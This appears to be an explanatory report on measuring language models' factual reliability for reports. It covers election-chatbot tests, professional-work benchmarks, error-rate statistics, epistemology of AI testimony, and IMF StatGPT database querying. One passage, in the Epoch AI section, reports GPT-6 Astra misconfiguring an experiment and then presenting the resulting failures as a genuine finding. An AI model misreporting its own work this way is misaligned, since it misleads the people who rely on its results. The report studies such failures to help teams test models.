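The best model also varies by subject. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported that when the test began in 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, GPT-5.1 in business and Grok 4 in health. The current overall leader may not be the best model for a particular office's questions.

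### Chatbots on how to vote

Most chatbots can search the web, but a recall test doesn't measure how well they use what they find. The US midterm elections of November 2026 prompted several tests of this. Voting rules suit such tests well because they vary by state and change between elections. According to ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), journalists and election officials increasingly use chatbots for research, so wrong answers can spread beyond the person who asked.

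NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (November 2026) reported on a test of seven chatbots conducted for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 14% of their answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated. The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Microsoft said it had since improved Copilot's election answers.

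Anthropic objected that part of the test used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The objection is reasonable, because a consumer app can add instructions and tools that the developer interface leaves out. But the nonprofit replied that it got comparable results on Claude's website. If that is right, missing safeguards explain little of the error rate. Claude's result also shows why it is risky to rely on a recall score, since a Claude model leads AA-Omniscience, yet Claude did worse than ChatGPT on these questions.

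Web search can introduce errors. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) describes a *Washington Post* test in which six chatbots made more than 3,000 voter guides for addresses in every US county. For a Missouri address, ChatGPT listed a US Senate seat that was not up for election. The chatbots often made such mistakes because they cited websites with false information, some of it apparently from AI.

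In the same test, the chatbots failed 48% of the time to say which congressional district an address was in. A score that counts only false statements would miss these failures, even though a voter guide needs the district. States United Democracy Center's *Research Finds AI Connects Voters With Authoritative Election Information Less Than 50%* reports that ChatGPT and Google AI directed voters to their state's official election website less than half the time. A test for reporting work should record missing facts and missing sources as well as false statements.

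### Long documents and whole reports

Reports usually draw on long documents, and their readers need the whole report to be right. GDP.pdf, a test by the data company Surge AI, has 100 tasks based on 4,592 pages of professional documents. In its version of the test, Artificial Analysis gives each model five attempts at every task and checks the answers against 1,275 criteria, about 13 per task. The main score is the share of attempts that meet all of the task's criteria. This is much stricter than the average share of criteria met, because a model that met each of 13 criteria 95% of the time, independently, would meet all of them only about half the time.

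Projects with many files are harder still. AA-Briefcase tests models on business projects that run over several weeks, with thousands of emails, spreadsheets, transcripts and other files. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that the top model, Claude Fable 5, met every criterion on 3% of the tasks. Newer versions have since replaced that model.

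The models that grade AA-Briefcase against its criteria are given the finished report but not the files it cites. They are told to check that a citation is present, specific and well formed, not that the source supports it. A report could therefore pass even if its sources don't support its claims.

A legal test closes part of that gap. Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers, supplies 120 private tasks from 24 areas of legal practice. Three models judge each piece of work, and the score is the share of judges that find it meets every criterion. Artificial Analysis also checks the work against the task's source documents. If the work contains a material hallucination (one serious enough to matter), the task scores zero. So a contract review that satisfies all three judges but cites an invented clause gets no credit.

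Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tests models on its own work, including research planning, data analysis and graphic design. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded the results against the standards they would apply to an employee. In October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led, meeting 65% of the criteria on average. Epoch would still have rejected or sent back every piece of work. It had already removed the task of making a basic chart from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try.

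While running a small experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set their output limit too low for them to finish, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Checking the 22% against the data would not have caught this error, because the number was correct and the explanation was false.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise in November with six models. None met Epoch's employee standard on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, even though the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. That gap is a good reason to test models on one's own work. In the research tasks, the models tended to stay with their first attempt and had trouble picking out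 the key findings. These are one organisation's tasks, graded by its own staff, so the percentages may not carry over to other offices.

### Running a test on one's own questions

A reporting team can run a useful test in a few days. It should draw real questions at random from emails, search logs or past reports, because questions made up for the test tend to be clearer than real ones. It should also include some questions that have no answer yet, such as growth in a quarter with no estimate yet, to see whether the model declines to answer.

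The team should write the answer key before it sees any of the model's answers. Otherwise the grader may accept a wrong answer because it sounds plausible. For each question, the key should give the value, unit, definition, source and date, and the acceptable rounding. For Italy's growth in 2024, it would give 1.1% in volume, from Istat's release of 22 September 2026. It would also list 0.7% and 0.8% as outdated, and 2.9% as the answer to a different question.

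Writing the answer key also exposes vague questions. Jackson and colleagues changed "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" to ask for a Privy Council case decided in 2020, because the original had many possible answers. A reporting team should leave some of its vague questions unchanged, because users will still ask them. For these questions, the key can require an answer to state which meaning the model chose.

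The test has to use the same product, instructions, search tools and effort setting as the real work. The argument over Claude's voting answers was about whether the test matched real use in this way, and Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate nearly triples when a setting changes.

Each question should be asked several times, each time in a new conversation, because the model's answers vary. Jackson and colleagues ran their questions once, after finding that a model's total score barely changed over ten runs. But individual answers can change from run to run even when the total is steady, and a reader of a report sees only one of them. For a test of data analysis, Artificial Analysis counts a task as solved only if all five attempts succeed. Under that rule, a model with a 90% chance of success on each attempt would pass about 59% of tasks, if the attempts were independent.

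People should grade the answers where possible, and they should not know which model wrote each one. A model can help grade a large test, but someone should first compare its grades with a person's on a sample. Jackson and colleagues compared several models this way and chose the one that agreed best with human graders. A grader from a different developer than the model being tested is also safer, since Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work.

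A single count of errors mixes trivial slips with serious ones, so the team should grade harm separately. An error is harmful if it could change what the reader does, so the harm depends on context. Rounding Italy's growth from 1.1% to 1% does no damage in a passing remark, but rounding its deficit from 3.08% to 3% of GDP would hide that the country exceeded the EU's limit. The team should also count questions the model declined to answer and facts it left out.

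A result is valid only for the system that produced it. States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* reports that Google AI changed its output during one of the election studies. From about 2 February 2026, it replaced some written summaries with lists of links, more often for election topics than for others, so a score from January would not have described what voters saw in March. A team should therefore rerun its test whenever the model, instructions, search tool or document collection changes. It should also keep the answer key up to date, because Istat's next revision could make a correct answer outdated.

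### How many questions are enough

A short test without errors proves less than it seems to. If a model gets 1% of answers wrong, the chance that it gets n randomly chosen questions all right is

0.99ⁿ

A model with a 1% error rate has a 61% chance of answering 50 questions without a mistake, so a perfect score on 50 questions is weak evidence that the error rate is lower than that. For 300 questions, the chance falls to 4.9%. After 300 correct answers in a row, we can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%.

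If a model answers n questions without an error, the upper limit on its error rate, at 95% confidence, is about 3/n. The limit is therefore about 6% after 50 correct answers and about 3% after 100. A single error in 300 answers raises the limit from about 1% to about 1.6%, and bringing it back to 1% would take about 470 questions in total, with no further errors.

Only different questions count towards n. Asking 30 questions ten times each gives 300 answers, but they test the model on only 30 facts. Asking 300 similar questions about one table has the same weakness, because they mostly test whether the model can read that table. Declined questions don't count either. If the model declines 60 of 300 questions and gets the rest right, the limit is 3/240, or 1.25%.

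### From one claim to a whole report

An error rate that sounds low for a single claim can be high for a report. Suppose a report makes 40 claims, each of which has a 98% chance of being right, and that errors occur independently. The chance that the whole report is free of errors is

0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 0.45

If a model gets 2% of claims wrong, more than half of its 40-claim reports would contain at least one error. Even a test of 300 answers that finds no errors shows only that the error rate is below about 1%, and at 1%, 33% of those reports would still contain at least one error.

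Not every error is harmful. If one error in ten is harmful, 0.2% of claims would contain a harmful error, and about 92% of the reports would contain none. This is another reason to grade harm separately.

Errors in real reports often occur together. A model that reads the wrong column of a table may get ten figures wrong at once. For the same average error rate, this leaves more reports with no errors, but more errors in the rest. If all 40 claims in a report were right or wrong together, 98% of reports from a 98% reliable model would have no errors and 2% would have every claim wrong. The true share of error-free reports is probably between that 98% and the 45% expected if errors were independent.

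Testing a model takes a lot of work when nearly every report must be right. If each report contains 40 claims and errors are independent, the model can get only about one claim in 780 wrong for 95% of reports to be free of errors. To show that with 95% confidence, the model would have to answer about 2,300 different test questions without a mistake. Checking the 40 claims in each report is less work unless the team produces a great many reports.

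## Whether a model may be a source or only a tool

Even if a model does well on a team's own test questions, the team must still decide what to let it do. Some philosophers and scientists would never accept a fact just because a model stated it, however good its score. They would use the model only as a tool, to write database queries or turn supplied material into prose, and would get every fact from somewhere else. The International Monetary Fund's tool-only design for statistics is based on the same idea. Others would treat a model like any other source and rely on it wherever it is accurate enough.

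The case for using models only as tools rests on four claims: developers train models to produce plausible text rather than true text, nobody takes responsibility for what a model states, fluent answers gradually make people less likely to check, and the world doesn't correct a model when it is wrong. These claims support different restrictions, so which restrictions are justified depends on which claims are true.

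### Training for plausible text

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell argued in *To protect science we must use LLMs as zero-shot translators* (2023) that nothing in a model's training requires it to tell the truth. The training text mixes facts with errors, jokes and fiction, and a model tends to reproduce whatever appears most often. Human raters then reward the answers they like. They can catch an obvious falsehood, but not an error outside their knowledge. Models therefore become most reliable on claims users can easily verify, which encourages users to trust them on claims they can't verify.

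Their remedy is to use models only for what they call zero-shot translation. The user supplies vetted material and asks the model to change its form, for example from bullet points to prose or from data to code that draws a graph. "Zero-shot" means that nobody trained the model specially for that material. In October 2023 they asked ChatGPT 3.5 to summarise the GDPR, the European data protection law, and it wrongly answered that processing personal data requires explicit consent. When they gave it a list of facts from the UK's data protection regulator to turn into a summary, it correctly described consent as one of several legal grounds.

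One pair of prompts to an old model proves little about error rates. The better argument for the method is that a person can check the input beforehand and compare the output with it afterwards. Mittelstadt and colleagues' claim that the method "can ensure LLMs tell the truth" is too strong. They admit that the output can still contain false information. For example, a model asked to write code with an obscure software library may call functions that don't exist, unless the user also supplies the library's documentation. The method also doesn't stop a model from leaving things out, such as the revision to investment in a summary of Istat's release.

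Hicks and colleagues (2024) put the complaint more bluntly. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (Reynolds, 2026) recounts that they applied the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's account of bullshit to systems like ChatGPT, arguing that such systems produce output with indifference to truth.

The reply is that a model's reliability can be measured whatever it was trained to do. Reliabilism, a theory of knowledge associated with Alvin Goldman, holds that a belief is justified if the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and Google Research, takes this view of AI systems. It argues that a system doesn't need to understand truth or intend to tell it, as long as it tracks the truth reliably.

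This reply refutes the general claim that a model's training disqualifies it as a source. The premise is also less accurate than it was in 2023. Reynolds points out that developers can also reward models for passing software tests or proof checks, which don't depend on a rater's preferences.

But a measured error rate applies only to questions like those in the test, and developers can easily describe those questions too broadly. Suppose a system that searches clinical guidelines does well on a medical test. If its developer concludes that it "answers medical questions reliably", users may ask about a particular patient, even though the answer depends on examination or blood test results that no guideline contains. Reynolds would describe the system more narrowly, by the records and checks it uses. How a model was trained still matters because it suggests where to look for errors, so a team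 should test obscure and recent facts especially hard.

### Nobody stands behind the statement

People learn most of what they know from what others tell them, which philosophers call testimony. Freiman (2023), in *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, writes that philosophers usually require someone who gives testimony to intend to tell the listener something, to be answerable for its truth, and to be someone the listener can trust in the way people trust each other. By these requirements, a chatbot cannot testify. The philosopher Elizabeth Fricker classes even recorded train announcements as fake testimony.

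A model also differs from an instrument such as a fuel gauge. When a driver reads the gauge, philosophers ask whether it works and whether the driver can see it properly. A chatbot, however, answers in sentences, and their content can itself be false, biased or misleading. Freiman therefore proposes a third category, "technology-based beliefs", for beliefs that people form from sentences produced by a machine.

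Christopher Green, by contrast, would count a machine's output as testimony if a listener hears the same content from it as from a person, understands it with the same abilities and has the same experience. Freiman objects that this would attribute intentions and responsibility to machines. Freiman also rejects the idea that a chatbot passes on the collective testimony of everyone who wrote its training text, because those writers never intended to tell the user anything and crediting them would draw attention away from the company that built the product.

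Iizuka (2024), in *Taking It Not at Face Value*, notes that Freiman doesn't explain when a technology-based belief would be justified. He suggests looking at how the reader uses the output. Someone who sets a clock ten minutes fast can see 1:55 and correctly conclude that it is 1:45, because the clock's error is stable and known. Iizuka found that ChatGPT often mistranslated philosophical terms into Japanese in recognisable ways, so he could correct its translations without trusting them. This works much less well for statistics. If a model gives Italy's growth as 0.7% on one run and 0.8% on another, the reader has no constant error to correct for.

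An institution can supply the responsibility that a model lacks. When a newspaper or a statistical office checks a figure and publishes it, readers rely on the institution, whatever software helped to write the sentence. People who trust weather forecasts similarly rely on meteorologists who know when to trust their models. Freiman points out that chatbot users have no such expert to judge the model's output for them. This argument therefore applies to a published report that someone has approved, but not to an answer that an employee copies from a chat window.

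Whoever approves a report also has to know something about the grounds for its claims. If an editor signs it without checking, readers have someone to blame if a figure is false, but no better reason to believe the figure. The testimony argument is therefore a good reason not to cite ChatGPT as the source of a figure, but it doesn't show that the figure is wrong or that nobody may use a model to find it.

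### Fluent answers and the habit of checking

A search engine returns a list of documents and leaves the user to compare them. A chatbot searches, selects and explains at once, then returns a finished answer. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, use the word "Epistemia" for the condition in which plausible language replaces the evaluation of evidence, so that users feel they know something without having judged it for themselves.

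High accuracy doesn't answer this objection. They argue that Epistemia persists even when every answer is right, because the harm is that people stop weighing evidence. They also regard retrieval and other tools as partial remedies that can make answers more persuasive while leaving it unclear who is responsible. An experiment by Ding and colleagues, cited in *Epistemic Alignment* (Clark, Shen and colleagues, 2025), supports that worry by showing that citations raised users' trust even when the citations were random.

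A direct answer can also deprive people of the unexpected discoveries they make while searching, as Marchal and colleagues warn, citing Shah and Bender's 2022 work on search. For example, someone who asks a chatbot for Italy's growth rate gets only that figure and misses the large revision to investment they might have noticed in Istat's release.

The term "Epistemia" comes from an earlier study, *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025), which compared models' ratings of news outlets with those of NewsGuard, a company that assesses outlets by a fixed procedure. The models tended to misclassify right-leaning outlets as unreliable, and centrist and left-leaning ones as reliable. This is evidence that models can judge sources by association, and a good reason not to let one decide which sources a report should trust. The central claim about Epistemia is that readers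 stop checking, and this result isn't evidence for that.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues base their claim on seven differences between human and machine judgement. They say, for example, that people start from perception while models start from text, and that people, unlike models, reason about causes and care about the consequences of an error. They also say that people can withhold judgement, whereas a model must always produce an answer. This is wrong about how finished models behave. GPT-5-mini declined most of the SimpleQA questions, and it would have got nearly all of those wrong. Quattrociocchi and colleagues would say that "I don't know" is just more generated text. But for someone deciding whether to use a figure, it matters more that the model declines the right questions than how it does so.

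In July 2026, Cabitza and Colombo (2026) gave a broader reply in *Beyond Epistemia*. They accept the warning but call the comparison unfair because it sets a person with colleagues, instruments, archives and professional duties against a model on its own. People on their own also misjudge their confidence and mistake correlations for causes. Science is reliable largely because written records, replication and hostile reviewers catch such mistakes. Telescopes and databases don't perceive or remember as people do, yet both contribute to knowledge when people control how they are used. Cabitza and Colombo therefore argue for judging the whole practice, from the wording of the question to the person responsible for the consequences.

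They illustrate this with two clinicians who use the same model. One asks a general chatbot, while the other uses a system that retrieves passages from an accredited guideline, displays them separately from the model's summary and shows where sources conflict. The second clinician must verify and sign each statement before it enters the medical record. This clinician can see where a claim came from and dispute it, even though the model is no more intelligent.

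Cabitza and Colombo are right that we cannot decide how far to trust the second system from facts about the model alone. But the example is imaginary, and it assumes that the clinician reads the passages before signing. A busy clinician who signs every statement out of habit is in the condition that Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe. Whether that happens depends on the reviewers and the interface, and we can find out only by observing them.

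In practice, the two camps recommend many of the same things, including visible sources, stated uncertainty and human review. Cabitza and Colombo add that an interface should sometimes slow the user down, for instance by showing missing evidence or an unresolved disagreement instead of a smooth summary. These recommendations are compatible with using models as sources, but they give a reason not to present facts the model recalls in the same tone as documented ones.

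### Whether the world can correct the output

The sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead" may come from a calibrated laboratory test, or from a model that wrote it because such numbers are common in laboratory reports. It means the same thing and could be true in either case. But if the amount of lead had been different, the laboratory would probably have reported a different number, while the model would have written the same one.

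Reynolds builds his account of reliability on this difference. He judges what he calls an arrangement, meaning the model together with the records, tools and people that can affect a given answer. An arrangement has corrective control if it can detect and repair a new error. This takes five things, which Istat's revision of Italy's growth for 2024 from 0.8% to 1.1% can illustrate:

- **Access to the target.** The new figure has to reach the arrangement, for example through a query to Istat's database.
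- **Detection.** Something has to compare the 0.8% in the draft with the 1.1% in the database.
- **An independent check.** The comparison must not repeat the original error, as it would if the checker used the same outdated copy of the data.
- **Attribution.** The warning has to be specific enough to act on, such as "GDP growth for 2024 is out of date" rather than "this report may contain errors".
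- **Uptake.** Someone or something has to change the draft in time.

All five have to work together. If a monitor detects that a thermometer has drifted but everyone ignores the alarm, there is no corrective control.

A model that answers from training alone has no access to revisions made after its knowledge cutoff. A user can paste in a revised figure, and the model can then use it for the rest of the conversation. The next user will get the old figure unless the product stores the correction and loads it again.

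This is a strong argument against relying on a model's recall for anything that changes, but a weaker one for settled facts. A printed encyclopedia can't correct itself either, and people sensibly use one to look up the date of a treaty. Reynolds himself expects models without tools to do well where text is plentiful, stable and a good guide to the facts.

Reynolds's argument also allows a model to be more than a tool, as long as it has a source of correction that suits the question. Guideline retrieval should help a model answer "What does the guideline recommend?" but not "What is this patient's potassium level?", which needs a measurement. He proposes giving a system retrieval and a measurement tool and testing each on both kinds of question. If retrieval alone helped equally with both, that would count against his distinction. He has so far tried the analysis only on simulated data, so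 his five conditions are useful as a checklist but not yet proven to predict errors.

### What would earn trust

Marchal and colleagues expect models to do more than serve as tools. They define an epistemic AI agent as a system that pursues goals, such as finding information, without sustained human input and actively shapes what people know. A system that investigates a question and publishes its findings would qualify. The definition doesn't require the system to have beliefs, so it is compatible with Freiman's view that a chatbot can't testify.

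They then ask what such a system would have to do to deserve trust. It would have to show competence in each field before anyone deployed it there, including the ability to tell established facts from inference, opinion and speculation. It would have to keep up with change, so that if it learned of a new pope, for example, it would also update related facts. Its conclusions would have to be open to refutation, with a record of the evidence and tools it used, how it weighed conflicting evidence, and the conditions under which the conclusion would no longer hold. It would also have to admit the limits of its knowledge and revise its views, as an honest expert does.

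Marchal and colleagues concede that current models don't meet all of these demanding standards. A model's explanation of its reasoning may be a plausible story made up afterwards, which makes the record of evidence less useful than it looks. They also cite research in which detailed explanations made people rely on a system too much. Their proposal still has an advantage over a permanent ban, because it specifies what evidence would change the answer. A team can apply it to one kind of question at a time.

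Marchal and colleagues' proposal also relies on libraries and universities to maintain "knowledge sanctuaries", protected collections vetted by people, so that AI output can be checked against them. Without these collections, one AI system could report a rumour from social media and others could repeat it as fact.

Questions of value are harder because they have no answer key from which to calculate an error rate. In *The Deliberative Deficit*, Flechtner (2026) examined 1,980 discussions in which five AI agents debated topics from citizens' assemblies, such as climate policy. By the usual measures of debate, the agents were about as respectful and well-reasoned as people. But they started with about a third of the diversity of views found in human assemblies, and discussion moved their views further apart, though it usually brings people's views closer together. Flechtner concludes that models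 can support people who deliberate but should not count as independent participants. A model's recommendation of a tax cut can't be fully checked against an answer key either, because even perfect figures don't settle who should benefit.

### What it costs to refuse a better source

Refusing to use a source prevents the errors it would have caused, but it can also leave people ignorant or send them to a worse source. Following Goldman, Clark and colleagues distinguish error, which is holding false beliefs, from ignorance, which is lacking true ones. They argue that few older sources can match language models in speed or in the range of questions they can answer, and that users have to weigh these advantages against reliability. They don't measure how much people lose by refusing to use a model.

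Suppose an official has 100 factual questions. A colleague answering from memory would get 20 wrong, and a model would get 12 wrong. If the colleague is the only alternative, banning the model adds 8 errors. But if the official can look up each answer in a reliable record in five minutes, about eight hours of work would avoid all 12 errors, or 42 minutes per error. Looking everything up is worthwhile if a false statement would waste more than 42 minutes of someone's time, as it nearly always would in a published report.

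The reader's own judgement also matters. Iizuka gives a formula for a reader who accepts some of a source's statements and ignores the rest. Let a be the share of the source's statements that are true, and b the chance that the reader judges a statement correctly, whether it is true or false. Then

share of accepted statements that are true = ab / (ab + (1 − a)(1 − b))

If the source is right 60% of the time and the reader judges its statements correctly 90% of the time, then out of every 100 statements the reader accepts 54 true ones and 4 false ones, and rejects 6 true ones. So 93% of what the reader accepts is true, even though the source is poor.

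This result depends heavily on b. A reader who can only guess has a b of 50%, which leaves the share of true statements at 60%. Someone deciding whether Italy grew by 0.7% or 1.1% without looking it up is in roughly this position. Iizuka adds that people learned to spot falsehoods by listening to other people, and nobody knows how well this skill works on a model.

Now suppose the source is right 98% of the time and the reader is still right 90% of the time. The reader rejects about 12 statements in 100, and 10 of them are true. If these are yes-or-no questions and the reader always follows their own judgement, they will be right 90% of the time instead of 98%. So people who trust themselves too much make more errors when they reject a more accurate source. The reader would do better to look up the 12 rejected statements, which takes 12 searches instead of 100 and leaves about one error in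 every 500 statements.

The argument is strongest for people who have no expert to ask. Marchal and colleagues describe a layperson dealing with a lawyer, a doctor or a broker. A model could explain the jargon, point out a conflict of interest and suggest questions to ask. This person has no ideal, disinterested expert to consult, so a rule that compares the model with one doesn't reflect their actual options.

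An average accuracy score can overstate the benefit of switching to a model, because scoring answers one at a time misses some effects of the switch. A thousand officials who ask a thousand colleagues will make different mistakes, and some will notice when their figures disagree. If they all ask the same model, they may all make the same mistake. Officials can also ask a colleague how they know something, and the colleague may remember a correction next month. People who stop practising a skill may lose it, so widespread reliance on the model can make the human alternative worse.

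### Choosing a role

The table applies four criteria to common cases: how much harm an error would do, how easily someone can check the answer, whether an authoritative record exists, and how good the available human alternative is.

| Case | Cost of an error | Ease of checking | Authoritative record | Human alternative | Role for the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known historical date in an internal memo | Low | Easy | Many reference works, rarely revised | A colleague's memory, often worse | Source of facts |
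| Inflation figure in a report | Medium to high | Easy if the answer names the series and release | Yes, but some series are revised | A statistician, who would also look it up | Interface to a database |
| Drug dose for a patient | Very high | Hard without clinical training and patient data | Yes for standard doses, not for the patient's condition | A pharmacist or prescriber, usually much better | Finds and quotes the official guidance; a clinician decides |
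| Summary of supplied minutes | Usually medium | Easy for what it includes, harder for what it omits | The minutes themselves | A careful note-taker, good but slower | Drafter from supplied material |

Recall is good enough only for the historical date. If a wrong date would do about as much harm as a right one does good, the model needs to be right only half the time, and Claude Fable 5.2 was right far more often than that on the much harder questions it answered in AA-Omniscience. Recall isn't good enough for the date of a minor council decision, which may appear only once in the training text, or for a date that decides whether someone met a legal deadline.

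How accurately the model remembers the inflation figure hardly matters, because it can query a better source. Even if a model recalled 99% of such figures correctly, readers would have no way to tell which 1% were wrong. The report should cite the statistical office, the series and the release date, not the model that retrieved the figure.

Choosing the drug dose requires two kinds of information. The official guidance gives the standard dose, and a model can help find and explain the right passage. The patient's weight, kidney function and other medicines have to come from the patient or their records. A clinician then has to combine the two and take responsibility for the result. For a patient who can't reach a clinician quickly, options such as the package leaflet are still better than a dose recalled by a model, and a model can help them read the leaflet.

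Summarizing the minutes is closest to the use Mittelstadt and colleagues had in mind. Someone who attended the meeting should read the summary, because they are more likely to notice if it leaves out an objection or turns a suggestion into a decision. If the minutes record a decision to dismiss an employee, the stakes rise from medium to high, and that person should compare the summary with the minutes line by line.

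## Getting numbers from databases and code

Copying the G7 countries' growth rates from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) publication *World Economic Outlook* into a table is a clerical job. In *StatGPT*, Tebrake, Boukherouaa and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 25 times to do this for 2018 to 2025, using the latest issue. They entered the prompt ten times in one conversation, once in each of ten separate conversations, and five times in a conversation with the latest issue loaded. According to the economics blog Conversable Economist, the answers were right 34% of the time in the single conversation, 17% in the separate ones and 14% with the issue loaded.

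These percentages must be shares of individual figures, because ten tables graded pass or fail can't be 34% right. A table for seven countries and eight years has 56 figures, so even the best of the three results, 34%, means about 37 wrong figures per table.

The 14% is the most surprising result, because a model with the publication loaded doesn't need to recall anything. Five attempts are too few to show that loading the publication made the answers worse, but it clearly didn't fix them. One possible reason is that a long report often reaches the model in pieces, with figures separated from their headings.

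The IMF's percentages are a poor guide to current error rates, because the models tested are at least a year old and newer ones do much better when given the right data. The published summaries of the test name only "ChatGPT", without a version or a test date, but the IMF's chief statistician, Kroese (2025), described the same failure in *Instilling Trust through Statistics* in December 2025. In October 2026, Yadav, Devadiga and colleagues (2026), in *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions*, gave eleven current models real price records for ten Indian mutual funds and asked for the funds' returns. When the question specified exactly which return to report, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were right every time, and most of the others were right on 75% to 99% of the questions.

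Finding the right data is a separate problem. Tyagi, Blagg and Gutierrez of the Urban Institute, a US research organisation, asked models about public data on education and work. The models explained concepts well, but their answers were much worse when a question needed a specific figure, such as enrolment at one school.

### Why a near miss is worse than a wild error

Kroese points out that most of the wrong growth rates were close to the right ones. This arguably makes them more dangerous than large errors, because an editor who sees 11% for Italy's growth will look it up, but probably won't check a figure of 0.9%.

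*Inaccuracies of Generative AI based Search tools for extracting data* (Market Research Society, 2025) describes a June 2025 test in which two data scientists asked several chatbots for the UK's quarterly GDP growth in 1973. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) gives 4.9%, 0.2%, −0.9% and −0.4%. Microsoft's Copilot first answered 5.3%, 0.5%, −0.7% and −0.1%. All four figures were wrong, but each had the right sign and was within 0.4 points of the official one. When the testers repeated the prompt, Copilot got all four right. Google's search summary gave 9.6% for the first quarter, although the top search result was the correct page. Anyone who knows British economic history might question that figure.

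A slightly wrong figure can also be a real number from an earlier release. The testers found two ONS pages with different figures for what seemed to be the same series, apparently because the ONS had revised the first two quarters. ChatGPT answered 5.0% and 0.1% for those quarters and gave the correct figures for the other two. Nobody can tell from the answer whether the first two figures came from an old release or a guess.

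Some wrong figures are close to published ones but match none of them. *Why the official statistics community needs StatGPT* (Tebrake, 2025) describes a chatbot that gave a debt ratio of 117.1% of GDP. The IMF's October 2024 figures were 123.256% for gross debt and 97.594% for net debt. The chatbot's figure lies between the two, so it looks reasonable to someone who roughly remembers either one. Tebrake's biggest fear is that people will use chatbots for official statistics because they are easy to use, and ignore the disclaimer because the results look plausible.

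### A query instead of a number

StatGPT, which the IMF developed with the software company EPAM, applies the tool-only approach to statistics. The model writes a database query, and the published figure comes from the statistical agency's own database.

A request goes through these steps:

1. The user asks a question in ordinary language.
2. The model translates it into a query in SDMX, a standard format that statistical agencies have used to exchange data since the early 2000s.
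3. StatGPT sends the query to the agency's API, an interface through which one program can request data from another.
4. The agency's database returns the value, with codes for what it measures.
5. A model writes an answer around the value.

A query is much more specific than a question. A query to the World Bank's database for the growth of the Philippine economy in 2024 contains the indicator code NY.GDP.MKTP.KD.ZG, the country code PHL and the year 2024. Someone who knows the codes can check all three in a few seconds and run the query again next month.

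The IMF says that this design returns the exact published figures "every time". That is true of the database, which returns whatever the query specifies, but it is too strong for the system as a whole. The model can still choose the wrong code in step 2 or miscopy the value in step 5.

Connecting a model to a database still removes most of the errors. FedScoop reported on a pilot study by fellows of the US Digital Corps, a government technology programme, in which ChatGPT and Gemini first answered questions about federal spending and local health data without a connection to the databases. They got none of the spending questions and 2.1% of the health questions right. When the fellows connected models to the databases through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking models to other programs, accuracy rose to 95% on both. The pilot also used Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model,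 so the before and after figures may come from different models. But a change of model would probably explain at most a small part of such a large rise.

At 95%, one figure in 20 is still wrong, or about two in a report with 40 figures.

### What the database has to provide

A model needs good metadata to choose the right series. Metadata describes what each series measures, in what unit, for which period and from which release. Tebrake gives the example of a request for "some economic growth and inflation indicators for the G7 countries". About twenty organisations could supply them, including Istat, Eurostat, the OECD, the World Bank and several parts of the IMF. For the United States alone, the candidates include gross domestic product, gross domestic income, the GDP deflator, the price index for personal consumption, and two versions of the consumer price index. If a database labels several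 of these just "growth" or "inflation", a model has to guess which one the user wants.

Tebrake and colleagues therefore ask statistical agencies to let other programs query their databases, to describe each series well enough to tell it apart from similar ones, and to set rules for who is responsible for the data. The World Bank has started on the descriptions. According to its *AI for Data*, staff use language models to rewrite the names and definitions of indicators clearly and consistently. OECD's *Protecting data quality in the AI era of official statistics* (2026) adds that statistical offices should track what happens to their figures after publication, including how chatbots reword them.

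StatGPT is not yet a finished public service covering every country. BigDATAwire's *EPAM Unveils StatGPT 2.0 Platform with IMF, Enhancing Global Data Accessibility* reports that version 2.0, from 2024, covered eight public datasets in its evaluation, and that more than 100 people from statistical organisations tried it. In July 2025 the Market Research Society wrote that the tool was still in development and had no connection to British data services, although those services already accept SDMX queries. The IMF's team hoped to offer it to companies such as OpenAI and Google so that their chatbots could send it statistical questions. The March 2026 paper still presents StatGPT as an initiative, with a longer-term plan for a worldwide index of official statistics that AI systems can use.

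PYMNTS's *Google's Data Commons MCP Server Anchors AI in Facts, Not Guesses* describes a similar product from Google, a server through which models can fetch current statistics on demand. A team that needs figures from only a few agencies can also build its own connection between a model and those agencies' APIs. For people who have only a chatbot, Conversable Economist passes on the IMF's advice to ask about the topic in general first, then settle on a dataset, and only then request the figures. This makes it easier to notice when the model has picked the wrong dataset, but the user still has to compare the figures with the source.

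### Code for arithmetic

Reports also contain numbers that no agency publishes, such as a total over several years or a difference between two regions. A language model can predict the result of a calculation the way it predicts a word, and the prediction can be slightly wrong. To avoid this error, the user can have the model write a short program and let the computer run it.

Suppose a report needs the total change in UK GDP over the four quarters of 1973. Adding the ONS's quarterly rates gives 3.8%, which is slightly wrong because each quarter's growth builds on the one before. The correct calculation fits on one line:

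1.049 × 1.002 × 0.991 × 0.996 − 1 = 0.037, or 3.7%

If the model writes this line as code, the computer will do the multiplication correctly every time. A reviewer can also see which four numbers went in and how the program combined them, which is impossible when the model outputs only "3.7%".

In *Trusting your LLM*, Dotter and Shao (2026) tested models on complex statistical data for the research firm Mathematica. The models were substantially more accurate when they could run code, although the improvement varied between model families. Models that could not run code made large errors. The models also differed in statistical skill, especially on questions of cause and effect, where choosing the method is harder than carrying it out.

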